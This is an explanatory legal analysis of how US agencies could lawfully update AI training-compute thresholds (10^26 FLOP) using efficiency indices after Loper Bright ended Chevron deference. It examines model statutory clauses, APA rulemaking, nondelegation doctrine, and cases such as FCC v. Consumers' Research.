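# Delegating technical threshold updates to agencies after the end of Chevron deference

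## Compute thresholds, efficiency indices and how a federal rule is made

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations a computer performs during training. The usual figure in American law is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it to US policy in 2023. President Trump has since revoked the order, but state laws such as California's SB 53 still use the figure.

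A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, so someone needs the power to change it. A federal agency is the obvious candidate. Agencies routinely set technical numbers, but three recent Supreme Court decisions bear on how they may do it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, the rule dating from 1984 that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much discretion Congress may give an agency, and *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the President's power to dismiss an agency's leaders. How far these decisions limit an agency depends a good deal on how Congress words the statute and on which part of the job the agency is doing.

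### Why laws count operations

Developers can measure training computation fairly exactly and estimate it before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives these as the main advantages of using it to define the most advanced ("frontier") models. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, so the amount used serves as a proxy for capability, and an early estimate lets a developer work out in advance whether the law will apply. Tests would measure capability more directly, but good ones are hard to build, and developers cannot run them before the model exists. That is a problem for a duty meant to apply during development.

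The weakness of a compute threshold is that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. When the 10^26 figure was introduced, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold was unfamiliar territory. But as algorithms improve, models need less computation to reach the same performance. Suppose a certain level of performance takes 10^26 operations in the year a law passes and a third as many a year later. A developer who trains a model to that level in the second year has no obligations under the law, although the model can do everything that worried lawmakers when they passed it.

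The biggest companies' largest models would still be covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024 becomes one of more than 10^27 by 2026, well above the threshold. The models that fall below an outdated threshold are those trained with less computation, either by a smaller company catching up or by a leading one making a smaller product.

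There is also a case for raising the threshold. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and some of the models they train will be unremarkable by then. California's legislature addressed each of these concerns in a different draft of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have included models that reached that performance with less compute. The final text dropped that test and added a cost floor of $100 million, so it would have exempted large models that cost less. In the 1990s, ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding the speed that defined a supercomputer under export controls, and the Clinton administration had to revise the definition repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. An update, meaning a legally binding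 change to a compute threshold, can therefore raise or lower it.

### The efficiency index and the update formula

An efficiency index is a published measure of how much less computation developers need, compared with a base year, to reach the same AI performance. Set the base year at 1. If developers can now match the old performance with a third of the computation, the index stands at 3. To keep a threshold tied to the same performance, divide it by the growth in the index:

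new threshold = original threshold × (base-year index ÷ current index)

If the threshold starts at 10^26 and efficiency triples every year, then after one year the index is 3 and the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^25. After two years the index is 9 and the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25. After three years the index is 27 and the threshold is 3.7 × 10^24.

A threshold measured in operations needs a correction for better algorithms but not for better chips. Better chips make each operation cheaper, by about 1.3 times a year according to an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but they do not change how many operations a given result takes. A threshold in dollars would also need a correction for chip prices.

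The threefold rate rounds up a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports as a doubling of efficiency every eight months, or 2.83 times a year. Other estimates differ a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which works backwards from models' estimated capabilities, gives a central estimate of about six, but its results for three families of models range from 1 (no gain) to 50. For frontier models, its central estimate is nine, with a range of 3 to 40.

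The formula compounds these differences. Starting from 10^26 operations:

| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Annual rates of twofold and sixfold both fall within the safety report's range, but after three years they give thresholds 27 times apart, which is a large gap for a number that determines who has legal duties.

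More data would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that the measured gain depends on the size of the training run and on the older method chosen for comparison. It extrapolates that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an earlier kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, which rebalanced the size of a model against the amount of its training data. The benefit of both depends on scale, so the same algorithms can show a big improvement in a huge training run and a modest one in a small run. A law that uses an efficiency index would therefore have to specify both the scale and the reference model, because the index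 has no single value without them.

### Measuring, choosing and binding

People often speak of "recalculating the threshold" as if it were one job. It involves three acts, and American law treats them differently.

Measuring efficiency is research that a university or private institute can do, and the result is not legally binding. Choosing the threshold is a policy judgment, because someone has to decide what level of performance should trigger a duty, whether the threshold should fall as far as the index does, and how much paperwork a small developer should bear. Giving the threshold legal force requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes.

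The Treasury Department went through the second and third of these in 2024, in a rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies. It had proposed several computing thresholds above which investors must notify it of a deal involving an AI system, and according to the National Law Review it settled on the lowest, 10^23 operations. The right figure depended on how many deals the government wanted to hear about, which no measurement could determine. The threshold bound investors not because of its technical merit but because Treasury issued it in a final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

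The update formula also contains a policy choice, because it holds performance constant. A legislator might prefer to hold something else constant, such as the cost of training or the number of companies above the threshold, which would require a different formula. Calling an update "technical" is rather misleading until someone with authority has chosen what to hold constant.

### Where an agency's power comes from

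A legislature can define a term in a statute, or an agency can define it in a regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that an agency can usually change its definition faster and has more specialists to draft it, while a definition from Congress has more democratic legitimacy and is open to fewer legal challenges. Many statutes contain a broad definition and leave the detailed one to agency regulations.

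A regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. If Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations in a statute and doesn't authorize an agency to change it, no agency can lower it to 3.3 × 10^25, whatever the efficiency index shows. Agencies have only the lawmaking power Congress gives them. The safest grant is an express delegation, in which Congress directs a named agency to define a term or set a number. Without one, the agency has to argue that Congress gave it the power implicitly. Even an express delegation can be narrow. The final text of SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor, which was set in the statute.

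The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. In the ordinary procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule. It then generally waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The process takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months. If efficiency triples every year, an agency that spends two years updating a compute threshold will finish with one that is nine times too high, unless it keeps revising the figure during the process.

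An agency can issue a rule faster by skipping the waiting period, or the whole comment procedure, for "good cause", which means that following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department's export control bureau waived the 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure, drop it or impose a deadline, because a later statute can depart from the APA.

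Once a rule is final, people it harms can sue. A court will set the rule aside if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it or skipped a required step. It will also do so if the rule fails arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which the court checks that the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. An agency that lowered a threshold based on an estimated sixfold annual gain would have to explain why it rejected estimates of twofold or threefold.

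To bring such a case, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court could remedy. A developer newly covered by a lowered threshold, or a trade association that has such a developer as a member, will have little trouble showing this. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule defining "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small and so lay outside the department's authority. The court ruled against the association in 2011, relying on Chevron deference.

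Someone who thinks a threshold is too high has a harder time challenging it in court. Their injury is a somewhat greater risk of disaster, which everyone else in the country shares, and federal courts usually find that sort of harm too general to support a lawsuit. A company above the threshold might do better by arguing that its rivals below it have an unfair advantage. Still, agencies that lower a threshold are likely to face much more pressure from litigation than agencies that leave it alone.

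### Three model clauses

Congress could write the power to update in many ways. Three simplified clauses mark out the range.

> Clause A: "A developer shall publish a safety framework before releasing a frontier model. The Secretary of Commerce shall enforce this Act."

> Clause B: "'Frontier model' means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than such other number as the Secretary sets by regulation. The Secretary shall review the number every year and revise it so that the term covers models at least as capable as those that 10^26 operations could produce in 2026, considering measured gains in efficiency and the burden on developers."

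> Clause C: "'Frontier model' means a model trained with more than N operations, where N is 10^26 multiplied by the efficiency index for 2026 and divided by the index for the current year. The Secretary shall calculate the index by the method in section 4 and publish N each January."

Under clause A, Congress neither sets a number nor delegates the choice of one. If the Secretary announces that "frontier model" means anything above 3.3 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary is interpreting the term, and a developer can argue for a different interpretation in court. Clause B is an express delegation. Congress states the aim and the considerations, and the Secretary sets a binding number by regulation. Clause C is a statutory formula. Congress has already made the policy choice, and the Secretary only measures and inserts the result.

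The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 fell somewhere between A and C. It set constant performance as the goal, as the formula does, but gave no method of calculation and named no one to carry it out. The clauses also differ in what happens if computation stops being a useful measure, for example because a new kind of system reaches high capability with very little training. Clause C would still produce numbers. Clause B might not help much either. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a power to revise a compute threshold may not include the power to use a factor other than compute.

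### What is in force and what is proposed

As of December 2026, federal law contains compute thresholds for outbound investment. Treasury's rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, bars covered investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences) and requires notice to Treasury above 10^23, according to a chart by the law firm Pillsbury. The rule originally rested on an executive order. On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the COINS Act, which put the program into statute as part of the annual defense bill, as White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* explains. The act contains no compute figures and leaves Treasury to set them by regulation, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This makes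 it the closest existing federal law to clause B. Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue new regulations, and the old ones stay in effect until the new ones do, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

No federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers in general. A June 2026 White House order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The binding rules come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026, and it was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three. All three set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California's count includes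 later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces.

In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would adopt the same figure and let the Commerce Department raise it, but not lower it, through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. The AI company Anthropic wrote another draft bill, which was circulating in October. The investor David Sacks, who opposes that draft, said in a post that its threshold was 10^25 operations and complained that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches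 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

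## What Loper Bright changed for agencies that set technical numbers

A developer who objects to a lowered compute threshold will usually first argue that the statute does not allow it. Chevron deference gave the agency a large advantage in that argument until June 2024, when Loper Bright required courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. The change matters a great deal if Congress has left a term like "frontier model" undefined, but much less if it has told an agency to set the number.

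### How Chevron deference worked

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" but didn't make clear whether that meant each piece of equipment or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency chose the whole plant, so a company could add polluting equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this choice using a two-step test. At step one, a court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the court enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable agency reading at step two, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

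*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) lists three assumptions behind the *Chevron* test: Congress means an agency to resolve the ambiguities in its statute, agencies know more than courts about the subject, and agencies have a better claim to make policy because they answer to elected politicians. The last two are easy to accept for something like a compute threshold. But an agency's expertise gives it no legal power unless Congress wanted it to decide, so the test depended on the first assumption.

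Chevron was also narrower than its reputation suggests. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that the doctrine never governed an agency's power to set standards where Congress had expressly delegated the choice. Chevron changed the result only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading of a statute but found it reasonable.

### One best reading

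*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day. The statute provided for boats to pay in three other situations but did not mention Atlantic herring. Two appeals courts applied Chevron and ruled for the agency. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the question of whether to keep Chevron, and overruled it by six votes to three.

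The majority relied on section 706 of the APA, which directs "the reviewing court" to decide "all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an ambiguity is not a delegation, because Congress may never have thought about the question or may have drafted badly. A court must therefore find the statute's single best meaning, which does not change after enactment. Roberts wrote that an agency's reading is "not permissible" if it is not the best one.

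Loper Bright also limits an agency's ability to change its interpretation of a statute, which matters for thresholds that need frequent changes. Under Chevron, an agency could change its reading of an ambiguous statute, sometimes after a court had adopted a different one. Now, if a court settles what "frontier model" means, the agency must use that meaning until Congress amends the statute or a higher court disagrees.

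Loper Bright rests on the APA rather than the Constitution, so Congress can change its effect by statute. The Congressional Research Service mentions several options, including more specific statutes, more express delegations and a law restoring Chevron. The challengers also argued that Chevron was unconstitutional, but the majority did not address that argument. It therefore remains an open question whether a clause ordering courts to defer to the Secretary of Commerce on AI would be constitutional.

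### Statutes that delegate a choice

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. The Supreme Court described several ways Congress may do this, including expressly delegating the power to define a term. The Court cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Congress may also empower an agency to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from an 1825 case, or let it regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

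In such a case, a court still confirms that the delegation is constitutional, determines its boundaries, and checks, under arbitrary-and-capricious review, that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. The court owes the agency no deference on the boundaries. If Congress lets the Secretary set a number of operations, for example, a court can strike down a rule that sets a number of dollars, however sensible the rule may be.

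Where Congress has not delegated the choice, courts give the agency's reading only Skidmore weight, named after a 1944 case. That weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Supreme Court added that an agency's view may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has kept it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

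An agency that revises a threshold every year does well on expertise but badly on consistency. It could reduce this problem by announcing its method in the first year and sticking to it. It could then argue, with some justification, that it had changed the number without changing its reading of the statute.

### Law, fact and policy in an update

Section 706 treats the parts of an agency's decision differently. Courts decide questions of law afresh, but they review findings of fact and choices of policy deferentially. An update to a compute threshold contains all of these:

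| Part of the update | Kind of question | What a court does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the statute lets the agency lower the threshold | Law | Decides for itself |
| What "at least as capable" means | Law, unless Congress delegated the definition | Decides for itself |
| How much efficiency has improved since the base year | Fact | Checks that evidence supports the finding |
| How far to lower the threshold, given the burden on small developers | Policy, if Congress delegated the choice | Checks that the agency explained its choice |

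Some questions fit more than one row. Suppose the Secretary measures capability with mathematics and coding tests, and a developer objects that Congress cared about dangerous abilities, such as helping to design weapons. The test scores are facts, but whether those are the right tests depends partly on what Congress meant by "capable", which is a question of law.

Lawyers call these mixed questions, and the justices disagreed about them. In a 1944 case the Court had deferred to a labor board's finding that newsboys were "employees" of a newspaper company. The *Loper Bright* majority treated this as a special case in which the board was applying a term to facts it had found. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, replied that deciding whether newsboys are employees is deciding what "employee" means. Even *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a defense of *Loper Bright* by the advocacy group Americans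 for Prosperity Foundation, concedes that it is still unclear how much deference, if any, mixed questions should get.

### The three model clauses after Loper Bright

Clause A, which leaves "frontier model" undefined, puts the Secretary in the weakest position. A court reviewing a lowered threshold will look for the best meaning of the term and give the Secretary's view Skidmore weight at most. The Secretary can fairly argue that a term may keep its meaning while the things it covers change, but that argument could support raising the threshold instead. If "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day, a model that matches last year's performance with a third of the computation is no longer at the frontier, and the threshold should arguably go up. To justify lowering it, the Secretary needs "frontier" to mean a fixed level of capability, which is a less natural reading. Under Chevron,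 a court might have accepted either reading as reasonable.

Clause B, which lets the Secretary set another number by regulation, closely resembles the nuclear safety law. A court would decide where the Secretary's discretion ends, not whether it would have picked the same number. The clause leaves the limits of that discretion open to argument, including whether the Secretary may leave some sufficiently capable models uncovered because of the burden on small companies. A court would decide that question of law without deference. If the Secretary does have that discretion, the choice between 5 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 belongs to the Secretary, who then has to explain it.

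Under clause C, the statutory formula, a developer can challenge only the measurement or the Secretary's reading of the method in section 4. The clause's safety depends on how completely section 4 specifies that method. If Congress forgot to specify the reference model or the scale of training, a court would have to decide whether it had left that detail to the Secretary. A judge who thought it had not would have to choose between technical methods to find the best reading, roughly as under clause A.

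### Justice Kagan's warning

In her dissent, Kagan listed AI among the subjects on which courts could now be expected to "play a commanding role", asking, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that Congress cannot write complete statutes, and that when the ordinary tools of interpretation run out, the remaining question is often not a legal one. One of her examples is whether a certain chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological products. Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident answering that, while the Food and Drug Administration has scientists who could.

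The majority replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical questions, and that judges do so with help from the agency, the parties and outside experts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that Kagan was probably overstating things somewhat for rhetorical effect, because Congress can still direct an agency to define a term. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for the order's reporting requirement and keep them up to date, and the paper argues that a statute with similar wording would probably preserve the department's power to set those conditions.

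This answers most of the warning for the threshold number, but less of it for the definitions it depends on. A statute may clearly let an agency set the number of operations but leave unclear whether computation used to produce training data counts, or whether two models that work together are one model. Congress can delegate those definitions too, but only if it sees the need, and Kagan's point was that it often won't. According to the paper, even carefully drafted definitions of emerging technologies often become obsolete. A very broad delegation would cover more unforeseen cases but carry more constitutional risk.

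### The small electric motor case again

The dispute over whether a 3-horsepower motor can be a "small electric motor" illustrates how much Chevron mattered in practice. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit considered a statutory definition that covered a "NEMA general purpose" motor of a certain type, built in a two-digit frame series (a measure of physical size) "in accordance with" the trade association's own 1987 standards publication. The association argued that this incorporated the publication's distinction between small and medium motors, which would exclude all motors above 1 horsepower and some weaker ones.

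Two of the three judges disagreed. They noted that Congress had set a horsepower range for other motors in the same act but none for these. They also thought the reference to the publication, which followed a comma at the end of the sentence, most naturally applied to frame size alone. They concluded that Congress had not clearly excluded the larger motors. At step two they found the department's reading reasonable, partly because manufacturers' catalogs advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in small frames as "general purpose". Judge Shedd, dissenting, thought the "obvious reading" was that the publication governed the whole definition, and the department had said as much while writing the rule.

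The department won fairly comfortably under Chevron, but the same case looks close today. The department could argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term by giving it power to set efficiency standards, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this would probably be less likely to succeed than the Chevron argument was. If the court rejected that argument, it would choose the better of the two readings itself. The department might still win, since the majority thought the text strongly supported its reading, though the majority expressly declined to rule that this reading was the only permissible one. The manufacturers would need to show only that their reading was better, rather than that the statute clearly excluded the larger motors, as they had to in 2011. They could also use the department's earlier statements against it under Skidmore.

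The department accepted that the whole rule would have fallen if the court had found the larger motors outside the definition, because the calculations justifying the rule included those motors. An agency that justifies a lower compute threshold by adding up the benefits for every newly covered model runs the same risk.

The dispute in the case was over which motors the standards covered. Nobody contested the department's power to set efficiency levels, because Congress had expressly told it to set them. A compute threshold is a technical number that also determines coverage, so a general power to set safety standards for frontier models may not include the power to change the threshold.

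The case also shows a risk for any statute that refers to a published index. Environmental groups wanted the department to cover enclosed motors, which counted as "general purpose" only in later editions of the publication. The court left open whether Congress had locked in the 1987 edition, so that the department could change its interpretation later. After *Loper Bright*, a court that reached the question would have to choose one permanent answer. If the publisher of an efficiency index revises its method, lawyers will ask whether Congress adopted the index as it stood at enactment or as revised. Congress can avoid that argument by including a sentence in the statute specifying which version applies.

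### What courts have done since

In the first large study, Loper Bright looked disastrous for new rules. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) covers the first six months after the decision, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. It includes every case that cited the decision in state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and the federal appeals courts (111), plus the 121 federal district court cases that seriously engaged with it. The lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time.

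An updated threshold would be a new rule, so the 84 percent figure applies, but it probably overstates the danger. Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of these rules anyway. Several courts reviewed some of them, including the Education Department's rule extending a ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, so a few controversial rules may account for a good share of the losses. Craig worries more about agencies that stretch twentieth-century statutes to cover twenty-first-century problems, which an agency with a new AI statute would not have to do.

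A later count is more useful here because it separates the cases by how the court reasoned. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors regulation. They counted a case as a win for the agency if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

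| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier ruling under Chevron had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute delegated discretion to the agency | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term, without finding a delegation | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

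The 89 percent figure is the best evidence so far that express delegation still works, but it is weaker than it looks because it comes from only eighteen cases. Also, a judge who finds that Congress delegated a choice has already decided much of the case in the agency's favor, so the figure does not show how often agencies win when they merely claim a delegation. Clause B would make it easy for a judge to find that Congress delegated the choice. The 21 percent figure also matters for thresholds, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it. If the department lowered it anyway, it would probably lose on the plain text.

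Skidmore weight seems to have made little difference to whether agencies won. Of the 49 cases in the fourth row, agencies won eight of the 15 in which courts considered the Skidmore factors (53 percent) and 19 of the other 34 (56 percent). In a few cases, judges used the factors against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice. That could hurt an agency that relies on clause A and changes its number every year.

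Agencies seem to win somewhat less often than they used to. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations reviewed from 2003 through 2013. The newer figure of 57 percent is only roughly comparable, since it comes from a much smaller sample that includes trial courts. Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, described the agencies' win rates as "pretty consistent" in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, though the department defends agencies in court and so has reason to say this. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation accepts the lower figure and welcomes it because it believes Chevron encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

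### Which words delegate discretion

Lawyers have started to dispute which words create a delegation, because so much depends on whether a court finds one. Kagan predicted this, quoting Justice Scalia's remark that the case-by-case approach before Chevron was "a font of uncertainty and litigation". Goodwin and Holm say it is unclear whether the Supreme Court's list of delegating phrases is complete or only gives examples. They found courts declining to treat "offense" and "crime of child abuse" as delegations, although they think a court could have. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation has the opposite worry, that determined judges will find delegations wherever they want to bring Chevron back.

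Appeals courts have recognized some delegations in fairly ordinary language. According to the newsletter Recasting Regulations, the Third Circuit treated a power to set "reasonable conditions" on relief money as an express delegation in *In re Yellow Corp.*, and the Second Circuit found delegated discretion when it upheld a Federal Communications Commission penalty against Verizon. A general power to make rules is probably not enough. Judkins, a speaker quoted by Thomson Reuters, said that such a grant would not trigger deference by itself, but one that gives the agency some discretion can.

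Small changes to clause A would therefore have very different effects. If Congress added that the Secretary "may issue regulations to carry out this Act", a court would probably still decide for itself what "frontier model" means. If Congress allowed "such regulations as are appropriate", judges might well disagree about whether that covers defining the term or only the details of enforcement. If Congress wrote that the Secretary "shall define 'frontier model' by regulation", even a skeptical judge would find it hard to deny that Congress had delegated the choice.

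## How much choice Congress may hand over: nondelegation and major questions

Express delegation settles many arguments about what a statute means, but opponents can object that Congress had no right to give the choice away. They would rely on the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that applies however clearly Congress writes. The major questions doctrine, a rule for reading statutes, requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic or political significance. A well-drafted power to update a compute threshold would probably survive both, though it could face a major questions challenge if the agency lowers the threshold far enough to cover ordinary businesses.

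### A tariff that followed production costs

The modern nondelegation test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about an adjustable tariff. Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on the chemical barium dioxide and let the President adjust it by up to 50 percent to equalize production costs between the United States and competing countries. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

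This is close to clause C, the statutory formula, with algorithmic efficiency in place of production costs. The main difference is that clause C has no band, so the threshold could fall by 90 percent or more.

The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with little guidance beyond general aims such as rehabilitating the economy. The Court has upheld much looser instructions than the one in *J.W. Hampton*, including an instruction to regulate in the "public interest".

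Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. In 2001 the Court contrasted rules that affect the entire national economy with a narrow technical matter, the definition of a "country elevator" for storing grain. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers few companies, so it's closer to the grain elevator definition. Lowering the threshold would cover more companies and bring it closer to the rules that affect the entire economy.

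### The quarterly telephone charge

The closest precedent for a regularly updated threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for low-income households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A 1996 statute requires telecommunications carriers to pay into the fund but doesn't say how much. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates the charge every quarter:

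contribution factor = fund's projected expenses ÷ carriers' projected revenue

If the fund needs 25 percent of carriers' revenue, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million.

The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit owned by an association of carriers, does most of the calculation for the FCC. It estimates the programs' expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. It submits the expenses at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if necessary and publishes the factor. It then has 14 days to change the factor before it takes effect. The factor rose from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change to the statute, partly because the phone revenue it applies to had shrunk.

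The nonprofit Consumers' Research asked the FCC to set the factor for the first quarter of 2022 at zero instead of 25.2 percent, arguing that the scheme was unconstitutional. When the FCC took no action, the group sued. The full Fifth Circuit ruled 9–7 in its favor. The court held that the combination of Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's delegation to the company was unlawful, without deciding whether either went too far on its own. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2025.

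By then, the quarter in question had ended more than three years earlier. The Court heard the case anyway because each factor lasts only three months, which is too short for a lawsuit to finish, and the group would have to pay again. Developers could probably use the same argument to challenge an annual threshold after the agency had replaced it, so frequent updates would not protect an agency from a ruling on its method.

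### Policy and boundaries

In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the "general policy" the FCC must pursue and the "boundaries" of its power, and found that it had. The policy was to bring basic services that most Americans already have to people who lack them. One boundary is that the FCC may collect only an amount "sufficient" for the programs, which Kagan read to mean no more than they need as well as no less. Another is that the FCC may subsidize only services that are essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

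The challengers wanted a numerical limit, such as a fixed rate or a cap. Kagan replied that a $5 trillion cap would pass their test without constraining anyone, while a standard expressed in words can be quite tight. Under the majority's approach, Congress can therefore let an agency lower a compute threshold without setting a minimum.

They also objected that the act describes universal service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must redefine periodically as technology advances. Kagan answered that the program would have become obsolete long ago if Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home. The FCC may fund different services over time, but it must choose them by the same criteria. This is the most useful part of the decision for compute thresholds, which also go out of date as technology advances.

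Clause B, which lets the Secretary of Commerce reset the number by regulation, should pass this test fairly easily. Its aim of keeping capability constant sets a policy and limits how far the Secretary can move the number. Without that aim, the clause would just allow "such other number as the Secretary sets by regulation". That would be uncomfortably close to the petroleum law of 1935, although a court might still find a purpose elsewhere in the act.

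However, the majority upheld the telephone charge partly by reading the statute strictly. The act tells the FCC to "consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and for years the FCC had treated these as factors to weigh against one another. The majority held that each was mandatory. A court could do the same with clause B by treating equal capability as a firm requirement, which would leave the Secretary little room to spare small developers. The clause would survive, but the Secretary would have less discretion than its drafters may have intended.

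The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because the challengers made no specific argument against them. Those provisions lack most of the criteria that led the majority to uphold the rest. An AI statute that let the Secretary cover "other models of concern" would carry a similar risk, even if its main threshold was safe.

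### An index from a private research group

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC had given government power to a private company. The Court has two main precedents on such delegation. In 1936 it struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that had boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency then approved, rejected or changed.

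The majority thought the FCC's arrangement resembled the 1940 law. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and can overrule its decisions. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan replied that it didn't matter how often the FCC approved the figures, as long as they could not take effect without its approval.

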